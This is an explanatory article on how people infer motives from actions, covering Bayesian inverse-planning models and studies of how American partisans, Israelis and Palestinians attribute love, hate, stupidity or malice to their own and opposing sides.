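# How people attribute motives to political opponents, and why they disagree about them

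## Inferring a motive from an action, and why the action alone does not settle it

Motive attribution is a judgment about why someone acted. In political and ethnic conflicts, people tend to explain what their own side does by loyalty or principle, and what the other side does by hatred, selfishness or bad faith. Psychologists, political scientists and some computer scientists have studied where this pattern comes from, how often the judgments are right and what changes them. Their work rests on the more basic question of how people infer a motive from an action.

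A legislator who votes against a spending bill may want to hold down the public debt, or she may have no view on the debt and vote as her party's leaders ask. She may want to deny a success to the colleague who wrote the bill, or to hurt the people the money would help. Or she may share the goals of the bill's supporters but wrongly believe that it would close hospitals it would in fact keep open. Her vote looks the same in every case. Researchers call this underdetermination, meaning that the same behavior fits several different sets of goals, beliefs and abilities.

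### Running a plan backwards

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gave a formal account of how observers infer a motive when the action alone does not settle it. It started from an expectation that the philosopher Daniel Dennett had described, that people tend to choose the most efficient way to achieve their desires, given their beliefs. In inverse planning, the observer works back from an act to the goals and beliefs that would have led a roughly rational person to it.

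The observer starts with a list of goals that the person might have. For each goal the observer imagines how someone who held it would choose in that situation, and so how probable the observed act would be. The observer then weighs that probability by how likely the goal seemed beforehand. This is Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{act}) \propto P(\text{act} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

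The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer saw the act. The term on the left is the posterior, its probability afterwards. The sign in the middle means "proportional to". The observer multiplies the two terms on the right for each goal on the list, then scales the results so that they add up to one.

To fill in $P(\text{act} \mid \text{goal})$ the observer needs a theory of how people choose. A theory on which everyone always takes the best option would break down at the first slip or detour, so Baker and colleagues used a softer one, the softmax rule:

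$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{\beta V_g(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta V_g(a')}}$$

Here $V_g(a)$ is how well the act $a$ serves the goal $g$, the sum runs over all the acts open to the person, and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. Suppose that, for a legislator who cares about the debt, voting no is worth one unit more than voting yes. If $\beta$ is 0, she votes at random, so the chance of a no is 50%. The chance rises to 88% if $\beta$ is 2 and 99% if $\beta$ is 5. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the same rule with costs in place of values, and applies Bayes' rule to goals and beliefs together. The list then includes the legislator who is wrong about the hospitals, as a kind goal paired with a false belief.

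Now let two observers consider only two explanations of the vote, thrift and spite, and agree that either would produce a no vote with probability 0.9. The first observer thinks well of the legislator and gives thrift a prior of 0.8. After the vote the posterior for thrift is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

Because both goals predict the vote equally well, the 0.9 cancels and each observer is left with the prior. The second observer, who gave thrift a prior of 0.2, ends at 0.2. The same happens whenever two goals predict an act equally well. Neither observer has learned anything about her motive from the vote, though each could honestly say that it was what one would expect from a person like her.

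An act is better evidence when the two explanations give it different probabilities. Suppose the legislator also votes against money for a road in her own district. A thrifty legislator would do this with probability 0.9, but a spiteful one with probability only 0.3, since she has no quarrel with her own voters. The first observer's confidence in thrift rises from 0.80 to 0.92 and the second's from 0.20 to 0.43. One more vote of that kind brings them to 0.97 and 0.69. They are converging, but slowly, and only because they agree about what a spiteful person would do. Under other conditions the same evidence can drive observers apart, which is the subject of a formal model of how people judge an authority's motives. An observer who thinks the legislator votes carelessly will also set the rationality parameter $\beta$ low. At $\beta = 0$ every goal predicts every act equally well, so even a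 long voting record would reveal nothing about her motives.

Baker and colleagues point out that infinitely many goals can explain any behavior, and that a more complicated goal can always fit better than a simple one. In their example, a person walking home from work strays a little from the shortest route. He may only want to get home and walk unevenly, or he may have had an errand at each bend. Under Bayes' rule, the more elaborate explanation starts with a lower prior, but good evidence can overcome it. If the man passes the same shop whether he sets out from the office or from the doctor's, he is probably going to the shop. The same reasoning applies to hidden agendas in politics. An observer who credits the legislator with enough secret aims can account for all her votes, including the generous ones. How steeply to discount such a theory again depends on the observer's prior. The difficulty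 is general enough that researchers have proved a theorem about it for machines that infer preferences from behavior.

### How far people agree about moving shapes

None of this would matter much in practice if people's priors were nearly the same, and in simple scenes they seem to be close. In a classic demonstration, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 undergraduate women a film, about two and a half minutes long, made with cardboard cut-outs. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Asked simply to write down what happened, all but one of the women described the shapes as living beings, nearly always as people.

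They told a second group of 36 to treat the movements as the actions of persons, and asked them ten questions. Thirty-five of the 36 described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". Thirty-three wrote that the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear, and 34 that the large triangle broke the house because it was overcome by rage at the others' escape. But their answers varied more when they were asked why the two triangles fought. Half saw two men fighting over a woman. Another 30% attributed the fight to the large triangle's character, saying it was a bully and needed no reason. Two women thought the other shapes had teased it, one thought they wanted back a house it had taken from them, and one thought it was a mother punishing her children for coming home late. So the viewers agreed on who attacked whom but much less on why, although no party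 or cause was at stake. Even those who thought the others had started the fight mostly called the large triangle a bully.

Heider and Simmel showed the film backwards to a third group of 44 viewers. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied far more. One was about a prisoner and his executioner, another about a husband and wife quarreling over a child. In one stretch of the reversed film, the small shapes move behind the large triangle. Four viewers who had described the large triangle as a coward, timid, cautious or a wrongdoer saw the small shapes chasing it. Five who had described it as, for example, a bully or a good businessman saw it leading the others, to lure them into the house or to rent it to them. "We cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves", Heider and Simmel concluded. A dog running behind a rabbit is chasing it, they wrote, whereas a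 small rabbit behind a big one is following. In terms of inverse planning, the viewers' idea of the characters served as the prior, and the same motion fitted either story. These groups were very small, though, and the viewers formed their idea of the characters from the same film, so we can't tell from the experiment whether that idea came before their reading of the motion or after it.

### Aliens and food trucks

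Heider and Simmel had no measure of how strongly the evidence in a scene supported one reading over another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum built scenes in which this could be measured. Participants from the subject pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, cross a small maze toward one of three squares marked A, B and C. The animation paused at various points so they could rate how likely each goal was. While the dot's path was the shortest route to both A and B, they rated the two about equally likely. Their uncertainty resolved once the dot took a step past the wall toward A.

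Adding a gap in the wall changed the ratings. If the alien walked around the wall when it could have gone through, people thought B less likely well before the alien turned either way, since an alien bound for B would have used the gap. They were reasoning from an option the alien had passed up, and the same reasoning can be applied to the legislator. Her vote is stronger evidence of thrift if she had a cheaper bill before her and supported it.

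Two further experiments asked participants to judge the alien's goal at an earlier moment, after they had seen the whole path, and to predict its route from a new starting point. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), by a team with three of the same members, added beliefs. In one of its scenes, a hungry student leaves his office, walks past a Korean food truck, goes around a building far enough to see a Lebanese truck parked behind it, then goes back to the Korean one. A third truck, which sells Mexican food, has not come that day. From this walk of a few seconds, participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and had wrongly believed that the Mexican truck was behind the building. In a second experiment, the researchers hid the food carts, told participants which the agent preferred, and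 asked them to work out from his path where the carts stood.

The table shows how strongly participants' average ratings correlated with the predictions of the best inverse-planning model in each experiment, and with those of a simpler rule based only on movement. A perfect match would give a correlation of 1.

| What participants judged | Participants | Inverse planning | Movement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
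| Maze: the present goal | 16 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Maze: the goal at an earlier moment | 16 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Maze: the route from a new start | 23 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Food trucks: desires | 16 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Food trucks: beliefs | 16 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Food carts: hidden locations | 176 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

These figures are high for psychology, but in the first row the movement rule, which guesses that the alien wants whatever it last moved toward, does almost as well as the full model. The two make much the same prediction in most of those scenes, so the case for inverse planning rests on the harder tasks. The evidence for inverse planning is also weaker for beliefs. Participants' judgments about beliefs varied more than their judgments about desires, and the movement rule matched them as well as inverse planning did once the researchers had fitted its weights to the answers. This matters for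 the legislator because the most charitable explanation of the legislator's action is a false belief.

The researchers also tuned $\beta$ to the participants' answers, and in the first food-truck experiment they left out five of 78 scenes because no rational agent would have behaved as shown. A fit to average ratings also doesn't measure how much individuals agree. If half the viewers were sure of A and the other half sure of B, the average would be an even split, and a model that predicted an even split would score perfectly. The correlations do show that, as a group, people's confidence rises and falls with the evidence about as it should if they were working backward from actions to the goals behind them.

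### What the scenes leave out

The aliens and the student belong to no party. In the last maze experiment, the experimenters told participants that each new alien might differ from earlier ones, so they should not carry over what they had learned. In the first food-truck experiment, they changed the agent's color and name from scene to scene for the same reason. The model in the food-truck studies accordingly starts with nearly flat priors over desires and beliefs. Such priors would not suit a legislator, who has a party, a record and a reputation, and whose observers have parties of their own.

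Participants also had no stake in the answers. Deciding that the student liked Lebanese food best gave them nothing to defend and no one to blame. They all worked from the same facts, because the maze was in full view and the food-truck display marked what the student could see at each step. Observers of the spending bill, by contrast, may dispute whether it would keep the hospitals open, and that dispute affects $P(\text{act} \mid \text{goal})$. Someone who is certain that the bill saves hospitals, and that the legislator knows it, expects a kind motive to lead to a yes vote, so her no vote counts heavily against her. Someone who considers the bill a waste of money thinks any decent person might vote no.

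*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) later extended inverse planning to social goals, so that a model can infer whether one agent is trying to help or hinder another. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) extends the approach to relationships. Helping and hindering are the closest these simple worlds come to friendly and hostile motives, but someone who watches one figure block another doesn't belong to either side. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2009 that it was not yet clear whether their results would hold outside the laboratory, and added in 2017 that people may overextend this kind of reasoning and see others as more rational than they are.

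Two voters from opposite parties who watched the student walk around the building would very probably agree that he had hoped for the Mexican truck. They might not agree about the legislator's motive if one of them depends on the hospital, the other pays the tax, and each has heard a different account of what the bill would do.

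## The love-and-hate experiments with American partisans, Israelis and Palestinians

The people who judged the alien in the maze and the student at the food trucks had no side in a conflict. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) studied people who did. They asked American Democrats and Republicans, and Israelis and Palestinians, why their own side fights and why the other side does. The motives they offered were ingroup love, the wish to help one's own group, and outgroup hate, the wish to harm the rival group. Either motive can lead a person to support the same air strike, so her support doesn't show which one she has, just as the legislator's vote didn't show the motive behind it.

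Waytz and colleagues expected people to explain their own side's part in a conflict more by love than hate, and the other side's more by hate than love. They called this pattern the motive attribution asymmetry and ran five studies on it. The first four established the pattern and examined what was associated with it. In the fifth, they told some Americans that whoever judged the other party's motives most accurately would get a bonus.

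### Democrats and Republicans

For the first study, the researchers recruited 285 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each to rate either their own party or the opposing one. Those who rated their own party read a question that began "When your party engages in conflict with the opposing party" and asked how much each of six feelings motivated it: empathy, compassion and kindness toward its own members, and dislike, indifference and hatred toward the opposing party. Participants rated each feeling from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much), and the researchers averaged the ratings into a love score and a hate score. Those who rated the opposing party answered the same items about its feelings toward its own members and toward the participants' party.

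On average people gave their own party 4.47 for love and 3.63 for hate. They gave the opposing party 3.53 for love and 4.56 for hate. If $L$ and $H$ stand for the love and hate scores, the size of the asymmetry is

$$A = (L_{\text{own}} - H_{\text{own}}) - (L_{\text{other}} - H_{\text{other}})$$

$$A = (4.47 - 3.63) - (3.53 - 4.56) = 0.84 + 1.03 = 1.87$$

$A$ would be zero if people saw the same mixture of motives in both parties, even if they thought both were hateful. On a seven-point scale each bracket can be at most 6, so $A$ can be at most 12. The 1.87 points also split another way. People rated their own party 0.94 points higher on love than the other party, and 0.93 points lower on hate. The love and hate scores average about 4.05 for either party, so participants thought the other side's feelings were worse than their own side's but about equally strong.

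The standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers spread around the average, ranged from 1.10 to 1.31. All of them are larger than either gap, so many participants probably saw more hate than love in their own party, or more love than hate in the other. Each participant rated only one party, so the 1.87 is a difference between two groups, not any individual's score.

The participants' average age was 28, 72% were men, and only 19% leaned Republican. According to Waytz and colleagues' *Supporting Information*, the pattern did not differ by party, but only about 54 of the 285 participants leaned Republican, and roughly half of them rated each party, which is too few to detect anything but a large difference. In the payment experiment, which had about the same share of Republicans, they rated their own party's hate slightly above its love (4.23 versus 4.02), though the difference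 was small enough to be due to chance.

The hate score was also a rather loose measure. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to a scale's items go together and has a maximum of 1, was 0.84 for the love items but only 0.59 for the hate items. Waytz and colleagues attribute the low figure to the item "indifference", a more passive kind of opposition than dislike or hatred, and report that their significant results held when they dropped it.

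The question also concerned a whole party, so each participant had to decide whether "your party" meant its leaders, its activists or the neighbors who vote for it. Participants had no particular vote or speech from which to infer a motive, so in terms of Bayes' rule their answers are closer to a prior than to a posterior.

Waytz and colleagues call the asymmetry a bias, meaning a "response tendency (rather than error)". Their ratings could not have shown an error, since nobody had measured either party's actual motives. If Democrats and Republicans describe the same party in opposite ways, they can't both be right, but one side might be, or the truth might lie in between. In their discussion, however, the researchers depart from their own definition and call the pattern a "misperception". Games provide some separate evidence about how real partisans behave. In *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup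 hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) found that football fans and party supporters were mostly reluctant to actively harm a rival group, except where the rivalry was a moral one.

### Israelis and Palestinians

In the next two studies, the researchers surveyed people about a specific act. Interviewers reached 497 Israelis by telephone, over 90% of them Jewish. The Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research (PSR), a polling institute in Ramallah, interviewed 1,266 Palestinians face to face in the West Bank and Gaza. It picked places, then households, then one adult per household, and sent a man and a woman to every interview so that one could always enter the home. Waytz and colleagues describe both samples as representative.

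The interviewers reminded people that Palestinians had fired rockets into Israel, that Israelis had bombed Gaza, and that many on each side supported these attacks. Then they asked why many Israelis supported the bombing: "Is it because of their love of Israel?" and "Is it because they hate Palestinians?" They asked a matching pair of questions about Palestinian support for the rocket fire. People answered on a scale from 1 ("certainly no") to 4 ("certainly yes"). Everyone answered about both sides, so these surveys, unlike the American study, compare each person's views of the two sides.

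The table gives the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Who answered | Whose motives | Love | Hate | Love minus hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans (scale 1 to 7) | Own party | 4.47 (1.31) | 3.63 (1.17) | +0.84 |
| Americans (scale 1 to 7) | Opposing party | 3.53 (1.27) | 4.56 (1.10) | −1.03 |
| Israelis (scale 1 to 4) | Israelis | 3.10 (1.04) | 2.30 (1.00) | +0.80 |
| Israelis (scale 1 to 4) | Palestinians | 2.23 (1.09) | 3.27 (0.88) | −1.04 |
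| Palestinians (scale 1 to 4) | Palestinians | 3.34 (0.69) | 3.29 (0.66) | +0.05 |
| Palestinians (scale 1 to 4) | Israelis | 2.77 (0.82) | 3.45 (0.57) | −0.68 |

The asymmetry was 1.84 points for Israelis and 0.73 for Palestinians, out of a possible 6 on this shorter scale. Interviewers also made people choose between love and hate as the main reason for each side's support. Among Israelis, 72% chose love to explain Israeli support and 90% chose hate to explain Palestinian support. Among Palestinians, 58% chose love to explain their own side's support and 83% chose hate to explain Israeli support.

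The two peoples differed most in how they described themselves. Israelis rated their own side's love and hate very differently, whereas Palestinians rated them almost equally. Waytz and colleagues suggest that the weaker group in an unequal conflict, which wants to change its situation, may find it more acceptable to express anger and hatred, but they did not test this. Another possibility is that the Palestinian respondents were more inclined to agree with any question, since they gave higher ratings than the Israelis did on all four kinds. That can't be the whole explanation, because Palestinians also divided more evenly over their own side's motive than Israelis did on the forced choice, where a tendency to agree wouldn't affect the answer.

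The surveys can also be used to compare what each people believed about the other with what the other believed about itself. The two agreed about Palestinian hatred, which Israelis put at 3.27 and Palestinians at 3.29, but not about Palestinian love, which Israelis put at 2.23 and Palestinians at 3.34. They disagreed more about Israeli hatred, which Israelis put at 2.30 and Palestinians at 3.45, than about Israeli love, which they put at 3.10 and 2.77. In these surveys, Israelis seem to have missed the love on the other side, while Palestinians saw a hatred that Israelis mostly did not acknowledge. The comparison is rough because one survey was conducted by telephone in Hebrew and the other through personal interviews with Palestinians. People's accounts of their own side are also not a record of its true motives.

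Some of the printed effect sizes make these gaps look bigger than they are. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Waytz and colleagues print values of at least 1.78 for every comparison in the Israeli survey, but the averages and standard deviations in the table imply values between about 0.8 and 1.05, which are still large by the usual standards in psychology. The main analysis also leaves out nearly a fifth of the Israelis because they gave no usable answer to at least one of the four questions. Some of them may have believed that fear, land or orders from above explained the attacks better than love or hate, but the survey did not let them say so.

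### Attributed hatred and the willingness to make peace

In their fourth study, Waytz and colleagues asked another 498 Israelis about the motives of a "typical Palestinian" who supports rocket fire. The Israelis again attributed more hate (mean 3.29, SD 0.95) than love (mean 2.52, SD 1.14), and 91% chose hatred when they had to pick one. The researchers focused on hatred partly because people who hate a group tend to think it is evil by nature, which leaves separation or destruction as the remedies. They reasoned that an Israeli who attributes such hatred to Palestinians would see little point in negotiating with them.

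To test this, they combined the ratings and the forced choice into one score, which is higher for people who attribute hate rather than love, and compared it with answers about a peace settlement. One question described a deal in which two states would exist side by side, each government would apologize and recognize the other, and both peoples would vote on the agreement. People with higher scores were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one) and less likely to say they would vote for the deal (−0.15). They were also less optimistic that an agreement could work (−0.10) and more inclined to believe that Palestinians' basic character cannot change (0.27). The score accounts for about 5% of the variation in willingness to negotiate and about 2% of the variation in the vote.

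Waytz and colleagues write in their abstract that the asymmetry "increases" such beliefs and intentions, but these data can't establish that. Someone who opposes a Palestinian state for religious reasons may come to think Palestinians are hateful because that makes the opposition easier to defend. Someone who lives within range of the rockets may both fear a deal and think the people firing the rockets are hateful. In neither case does a belief about hatred have to change anyone's mind about the deal, and the survey, taken at one time, can't distinguish these cases from one in which it did. The researchers did not ask Palestinians these questions in this study.

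The link is also more complicated than the single score suggests. When the researchers analysed the two ratings separately, Israelis who attributed more hate to Palestinians were less willing to negotiate (−0.32) and to vote for the deal (−0.20), as the researchers expected. But Israelis who credited Palestinians with more love of their own people were also slightly less willing to negotiate (−0.11), and their voting intentions did not differ significantly. Perhaps they saw devotion to the Palestinian cause as another obstacle. These results suggest that pessimism goes with believing the other side hates us, and that believing they also love their own people does little to offset it.

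The same study also tried to soften these judgments. Before the questions, the researchers asked some participants to imagine how a typical Palestinian thinks about what has happened, and others to imagine how a typical Palestinian cares for family and feels pain when a loved one dies. The rest received neither instruction. The exercises didn't change how much love or hate the Israelis attributed. They did lead participants to expect more Israelis to vote for the deal, which may mean the exercises changed their view of their own side more than of the other.

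### Repeating the American study

Hughes and Stewart (2025) wrote in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* that nobody had replicated the effect in the eleven years since the original paper. Through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, they surveyed 635 Americans in December 2018 and 641 starting in May 2019. Three months after the second survey, they questioned 500 of the same people again. They used the design of the first study by Waytz and colleagues, in which each person rated one party, but replaced "indifference" in the hate score with "disdain". Cronbach's alpha for the hate score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

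The asymmetry appeared all three times. Its size in such designs is usually reported as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that it accounts for once other effects are set aside. Waytz and colleagues had found 0.23. Hughes and Stewart found 0.26 in each of their samples and 0.32 at the retest. Their regression results imply that, for a person who felt an average amount of threat from the other party, the asymmetry was roughly 2.8 points on the scale in 2018, 2.5 in the first survey of 2019 and 3.1 three months later, against 1.87 in the original study. These larger figures don't establish that American partisans had grown more suspicious of each other, because the new hate score left out the mildest item and the participants came from a different website.

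Hughes and Stewart had more Republicans and a better balance between the parties, with 277 Republicans among the 641 people in their second sample. They found that political orientation made no difference to their main results. In the second sample, the strength of a person's attachment to their party made no difference either. They had dropped a few participants whose party and ideology did not match, such as Republicans who called themselves extremely liberal. One might expect these people to be the least partisan, but dropping them did not alter the results.

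Hughes and Stewart were mainly interested in threat. Participants answered a 24-item questionnaire on how far the other party threatened their own side's resources and values, with items such as "the other party holds too many positions of power and responsibility in this country". Hughes and Stewart considered that people who feel threatened might judge their own party's motives more favorably, the other party's less favorably, or both. Much earlier research suggests the first, because it finds that people more often favor their own group than disparage another.

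People who felt more threatened rated the other party's motives more harshly, but rated their own party's about the same. Someone whose sense of threat was one standard deviation above average scored the other party's love minus its hate 1.17 points lower in the 2018 sample, 0.92 points lower in the first survey of 2019 and 0.82 points lower at the retest. Ratings of their own party differed by only 0.04 points each time, well within chance. The 2018 figures imply that even people one standard deviation below average for threat scored their own party about 1.6 points higher than the other party, while the gap was about 3.9 points among people one standard deviation above average.

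People who think the other party hates them may feel threatened by it as a result, so the judgment about motives could cause the sense of threat. To try to find out which came first, Hughes and Stewart used the threat that people reported in May 2019 to predict the motives they attributed three months later. Threat predicted the motives people attributed to the other party but not to their own, and it explained only 3.5% of the variation in ratings of the other party. The model also did not control for how the same people had judged the other party's motives in the first survey, so it can't show that the threat came before the judgment. Hughes and Stewart measured threat but did not manipulate it, did not preregister the studies, and say that they can't draw causal conclusions.

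### Later surveys and other conflicts

The 2014 surveys of Israelis and Palestinians came before the war that began with Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023. Nils Mallock and Jeremy Ginges, who co-wrote the original paper, asked similar questions in early January 2025, days before a ceasefire was announced. They described the results for general readers in *We interviewed hundreds of Israelis and Gazans*, published in The African Mirror. They surveyed more than 1,400 people, Jewish Israelis through an online panel and Gazans in person. As in 2014, each population said that its own side's violence was motivated more by love of its own people than by hate, and that the other side's was motivated more by hate. The article gives no averages, so we can't tell whether the gaps had widened since 2014, and the work had not yet been peer reviewed.

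Mallock and Ginges also found that Israelis who thought Gazans acted more from hate were more likely to see the October 7 attacks as a sign of genocidal intent. In both populations, people who believed the other side acted from hate had a stronger wish for separation and were less willing to accept proposals for reconciliation. People who had lost their homes or had close relatives affected by the war did not hold more extreme attitudes than others. This is some evidence against the idea that personal suffering explains the correlations in the fourth study, though the two surveys asked about different things.

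*A fundamental cognitive bias increases support for violence against civilians*, a preprint on studies with 2,462 people in Gaza and Israel, contrasts hate with defensive motives rather than with love. Defensive motives may be closer to what people have in mind when they support an attack. The preprint defines "hate-motive bias" as a tendency to overestimate the other side's hate and underestimate its wish to defend itself, and unlike the 2014 paper, it calls this an error. People with more of this bias were more likely to support violence against civilians, even after the researchers controlled for ideology, dehumanization and perceived threat. This result matters because Hughes and Stewart had left open whether threat might explain most of what a judgment of hatred predicts. But calling the tendency an error requires an independent measure of how much hate the other side really feels, which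 is harder to get than a rating.

Israelis and Palestinians also attribute similar aims to each other in polls. PSR's *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2024), a joint poll with Tel Aviv University in July 2024, found that a majority on each side believed the other sought to commit genocide. According to Tel Aviv University's *The Palestinian-Israeli Pulse, September 2024* (2024), 61% of Palestinians chose genocide as Israel's aim in the war, and another 27% chose conquering the land and expelling them. *Almost three quarters of Palestinians approve of Oct 7 attack*, in The Jewish Independent, reports corresponding figures of 66% and 27% for Jewish Israelis. An aim is different from a motive, since people might want to drive another group out because of fear or a desire for land as well as hatred. But people who think the other side has such an aim will find it hard to see its motives as benign.

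There is less evidence from other conflicts, and it comes from different questions. Hunter, Giles and Stringer (2026) write in *Cultural Correlates of Attribution and Self-Evaluation* that Protestants and Catholics in Northern Ireland explain violence by their own side very differently from violence by the other side, and that their explanations generally support what their own side did. That fits the Israeli and Palestinian results, but the finding concerns explanations in general and includes no ratings of love and hate to compare with those in the table.

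## Whether opponents are seen as selfish, malicious, biased or stupid

The surveys of love and hate offered people two motives to choose from, but someone who thinks an opponent is wrong can explain it in other ways. If an observer is sure the legislator was wrong to vote against the spending bill, he may think she put her own interests ahead of the patients' or wanted them to suffer. Or he may think that party loyalty distorted her view of the evidence, that she isn't clever enough to follow the budget, or that nobody had told her what the bill would do. The first two explanations, selfishness and malice, find fault with her values, while bias, stupidity and ignorance are faults in her reasoning.

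Some simple arithmetic shows why the vote can't settle which of them is right. Suppose the observer values the benefit to the patients at 10 and the cost of the bill at 6. Let $p$ be the probability that the bill keeps the hospital open, and $w$ the weight a legislator gives to the patients' welfare. She should vote yes if

$$p \times w \times 10 > 6$$

The observer sets $p$ at 0.9 and $w$ at 1, gets 9, and would vote yes. If the legislator shares his values but sets $p$ at 0.5, she gets 5 and votes no. If she shares his beliefs but gives the patients half weight, she gets 4.5 and also votes no. If she wishes them harm, $w$ is negative. The observer can therefore explain her vote by a difference in beliefs alone or a difference in values alone.

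The choice affects what he does next. Good evidence could win over a misinformed legislator, since raising her $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 would bring her total to 7. A biased legislator might discount the same evidence. A selfish one would vote no even if she were certain the bill would work, but she might accept a bill that cost 4. Neither approach would help with a hostile legislator, and proof that the bill worked would only make her more opposed to it.

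The line between selfishness and bias is not always clear. A legislator who doesn't want to pay for the bill, and so persuades herself that it is useless, has both a selfish wish and a distorted belief. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) counts self-interest among the biases that affect judgment, whereas *Hanlon's Razor* (Ballantyne and Ditto, 2021) counts unwarranted self-interest as a moral defect.

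### Selfish motives

Reeder, Pryor, Wohl and Griswell's *On Attributing Negative Motives to Others Who Disagree With Our Opinions* (2005) describes four studies of how people explain opposing views on the Iraq war, abortion and gay marriage. According to Ballantyne and Ditto, people tended to attribute self-interest and other negative motives to those who disagreed with them. Reeder and colleagues called this "egocentric motive attribution", because observers use their own opinion as the standard for judging other people's motives. Supporters and opponents of the Iraq war had the same tendency, according to a Washington Post report relayed in *Only Evil People Disagree with Me* (2007), on the blog Threads from Henry's Web. Each side attributed the views of people who agreed with it to ethics and principle, and the views of its opponents to narrow self-interest.

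Participants were also wary of hidden motives on the other side and tended to doubt that their opponents knew their own motives. The second suspicion implies self-deception, so even a study about motives found doubts about how opponents reason.

The effect was concentrated among people who were strongly involved in the issue. Hughes and Stewart found that strength of attachment to a party made no difference to the love-and-hate asymmetry. Both findings can be true, because a person can care a great deal about abortion and little about either party, and the two teams asked about different motives. If involvement in the issue is what matters, the people most likely to campaign and argue are also the harshest judges of their opponents, and an opponent who meets only campaigners will overestimate how harshly the public judges him.

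Some disputes are about whether a fault lies in values or in reasoning. *You're Not Just Wrong -- You're Evil* (Rule, 2007) quotes the Washington Post on one such dispute after the invasion of Iraq. Opponents of the war believed that President Bush and his allies had deliberately misled the country. Supporters conceded that the administration had made mistakes, especially about whether Saddam Hussein had weapons, but denied that anyone had meant to deceive.

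### More stupid than evil

The columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote that conservatives think liberals are stupid and liberals think conservatives are evil. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* (Hartman, Hester and Gray, 2022) tested this claim in four studies with 1,660 Americans. Participants rated their own side and the other side on twelve descriptions. Six were about unintelligence: not smart, irrational, not thinking clearly, illogical, not appreciating facts, and impossible to reason with. The other six were about immorality: not good people, immoral, having bad intentions, having bad moral character, willing to harm others, and not caring about others.

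In the first two studies, participants said how many liberals or conservatives fitted each description, from 1 (almost no one) to 7 (almost everyone). In the later two, they said how well each description fitted the average Democrat or Republican. The second study took place three weeks after North Carolina voted on six constitutional amendments in 2018. Residents learned that conservatives had generally approved all six and liberals had generally rejected them, and rated how much each of the twelve descriptions explained those votes.

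| Study | Participants | Own side: unintelligent | Own side: immoral | Other side: unintelligent | Other side: immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 304 liberals, 177 conservatives | 2.75 | 2.46 | 4.44 | 3.67 |
| 2 (state amendments) | 209 liberals, 161 conservatives | 2.34 | 1.88 | 4.18 | 3.19 |
| 3 | 312 Democrats, 321 Republicans | 2.00 | 1.89 | 4.35 | 3.98 |
| 4 | 96 Democrats, 80 Republicans | 2.33 | 2.16 | 4.87 | 4.18 |

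In every study, people on both sides rated their opponents as more unintelligent than immoral. A few results slightly support Krauthammer's view. In the second study, conservatives had a somewhat stronger tendency to see opponents as especially unintelligent, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). In the third, Democrats judged Republicans more harshly overall than Republicans judged Democrats. In the fourth, participants also guessed how the average member of each party saw the other. They mostly guessed that each party would see the other as more unintelligent than immoral, but Republicans thought Democrats considered them equally unintelligent and immoral. Both sides expected harsher ratings than people actually gave.

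The third study was meant to be representative of the country, but it represents attentive partisans at best, because the researchers excluded 501 of its 1,350 recruits for failing attention checks and another 216 for being independents. They also collected all their data before the January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

"Stupid" is a loose label for what these studies measured. Of the six unintelligence items, only "not smart" is clearly about ability. An opponent who is irrational or impossible to reason with might be clever but biased. The immorality items also mix selfishness (not caring about others) with hostility (being willing to harm others). So the ratings compare faults of reasoning with faults of value, but they don't show whether people see their opponents as stupid or biased, or as selfish or hostile.

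Earlier polls disagreed about whether partisans see their opponents as more immoral or more unintelligent. Hartman and colleagues cite a Pew poll in which 55% of Republicans called Democrats more immoral than the average American, and 47% of Democrats said the same of Republicans. Only 36% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats called the other party more unintelligent. But in an Axios poll that let people pick adjectives, both parties chose "ignorant" for the other more often than "evil". Hartman and colleagues doubt Pew's question, because about half of Americans belong to the other side and it's unclear what "average" meant. The choice of words may also matter, since "ignorant" is milder than "unintelligent" and "evil" is stronger than "immoral". Partisans may think the other side is badly informed and unreasonable without thinking it is less intelligent.

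Wording could also explain some of the gap in the table, if people find it easier to call anyone irrational than immoral. In the first two studies, participants rated their own side higher on unintelligence than on immorality too. But the gap was wider for opponents in all four studies, so wording is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Whether this conflicts with the hate findings

The finding that Americans rate the other party as more motivated by hate than love is compatible with the finding that they think it more stupid than evil, because the two sets of studies asked different questions. Waytz and colleagues asked what motivates a party when it engages in conflict, and did not offer answers such as confusion or bad information. Hartman and colleagues mostly asked what the people on the other side are like. A Democrat could think most Republicans are decent people who believe false things,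 and also think that hatred drives the Republican Party when it fights the Democrats.

On average, participants also rated the other side 1.2 to 2.1 points more immoral than their own on the seven-point scale. In the third study, that difference (2.09) was almost as large as the difference in unintelligence (2.35). But the other party's average immorality rating in that study was 3.98, almost exactly neutral on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Most partisans therefore don't seem to think that the other party's average supporter is evil.

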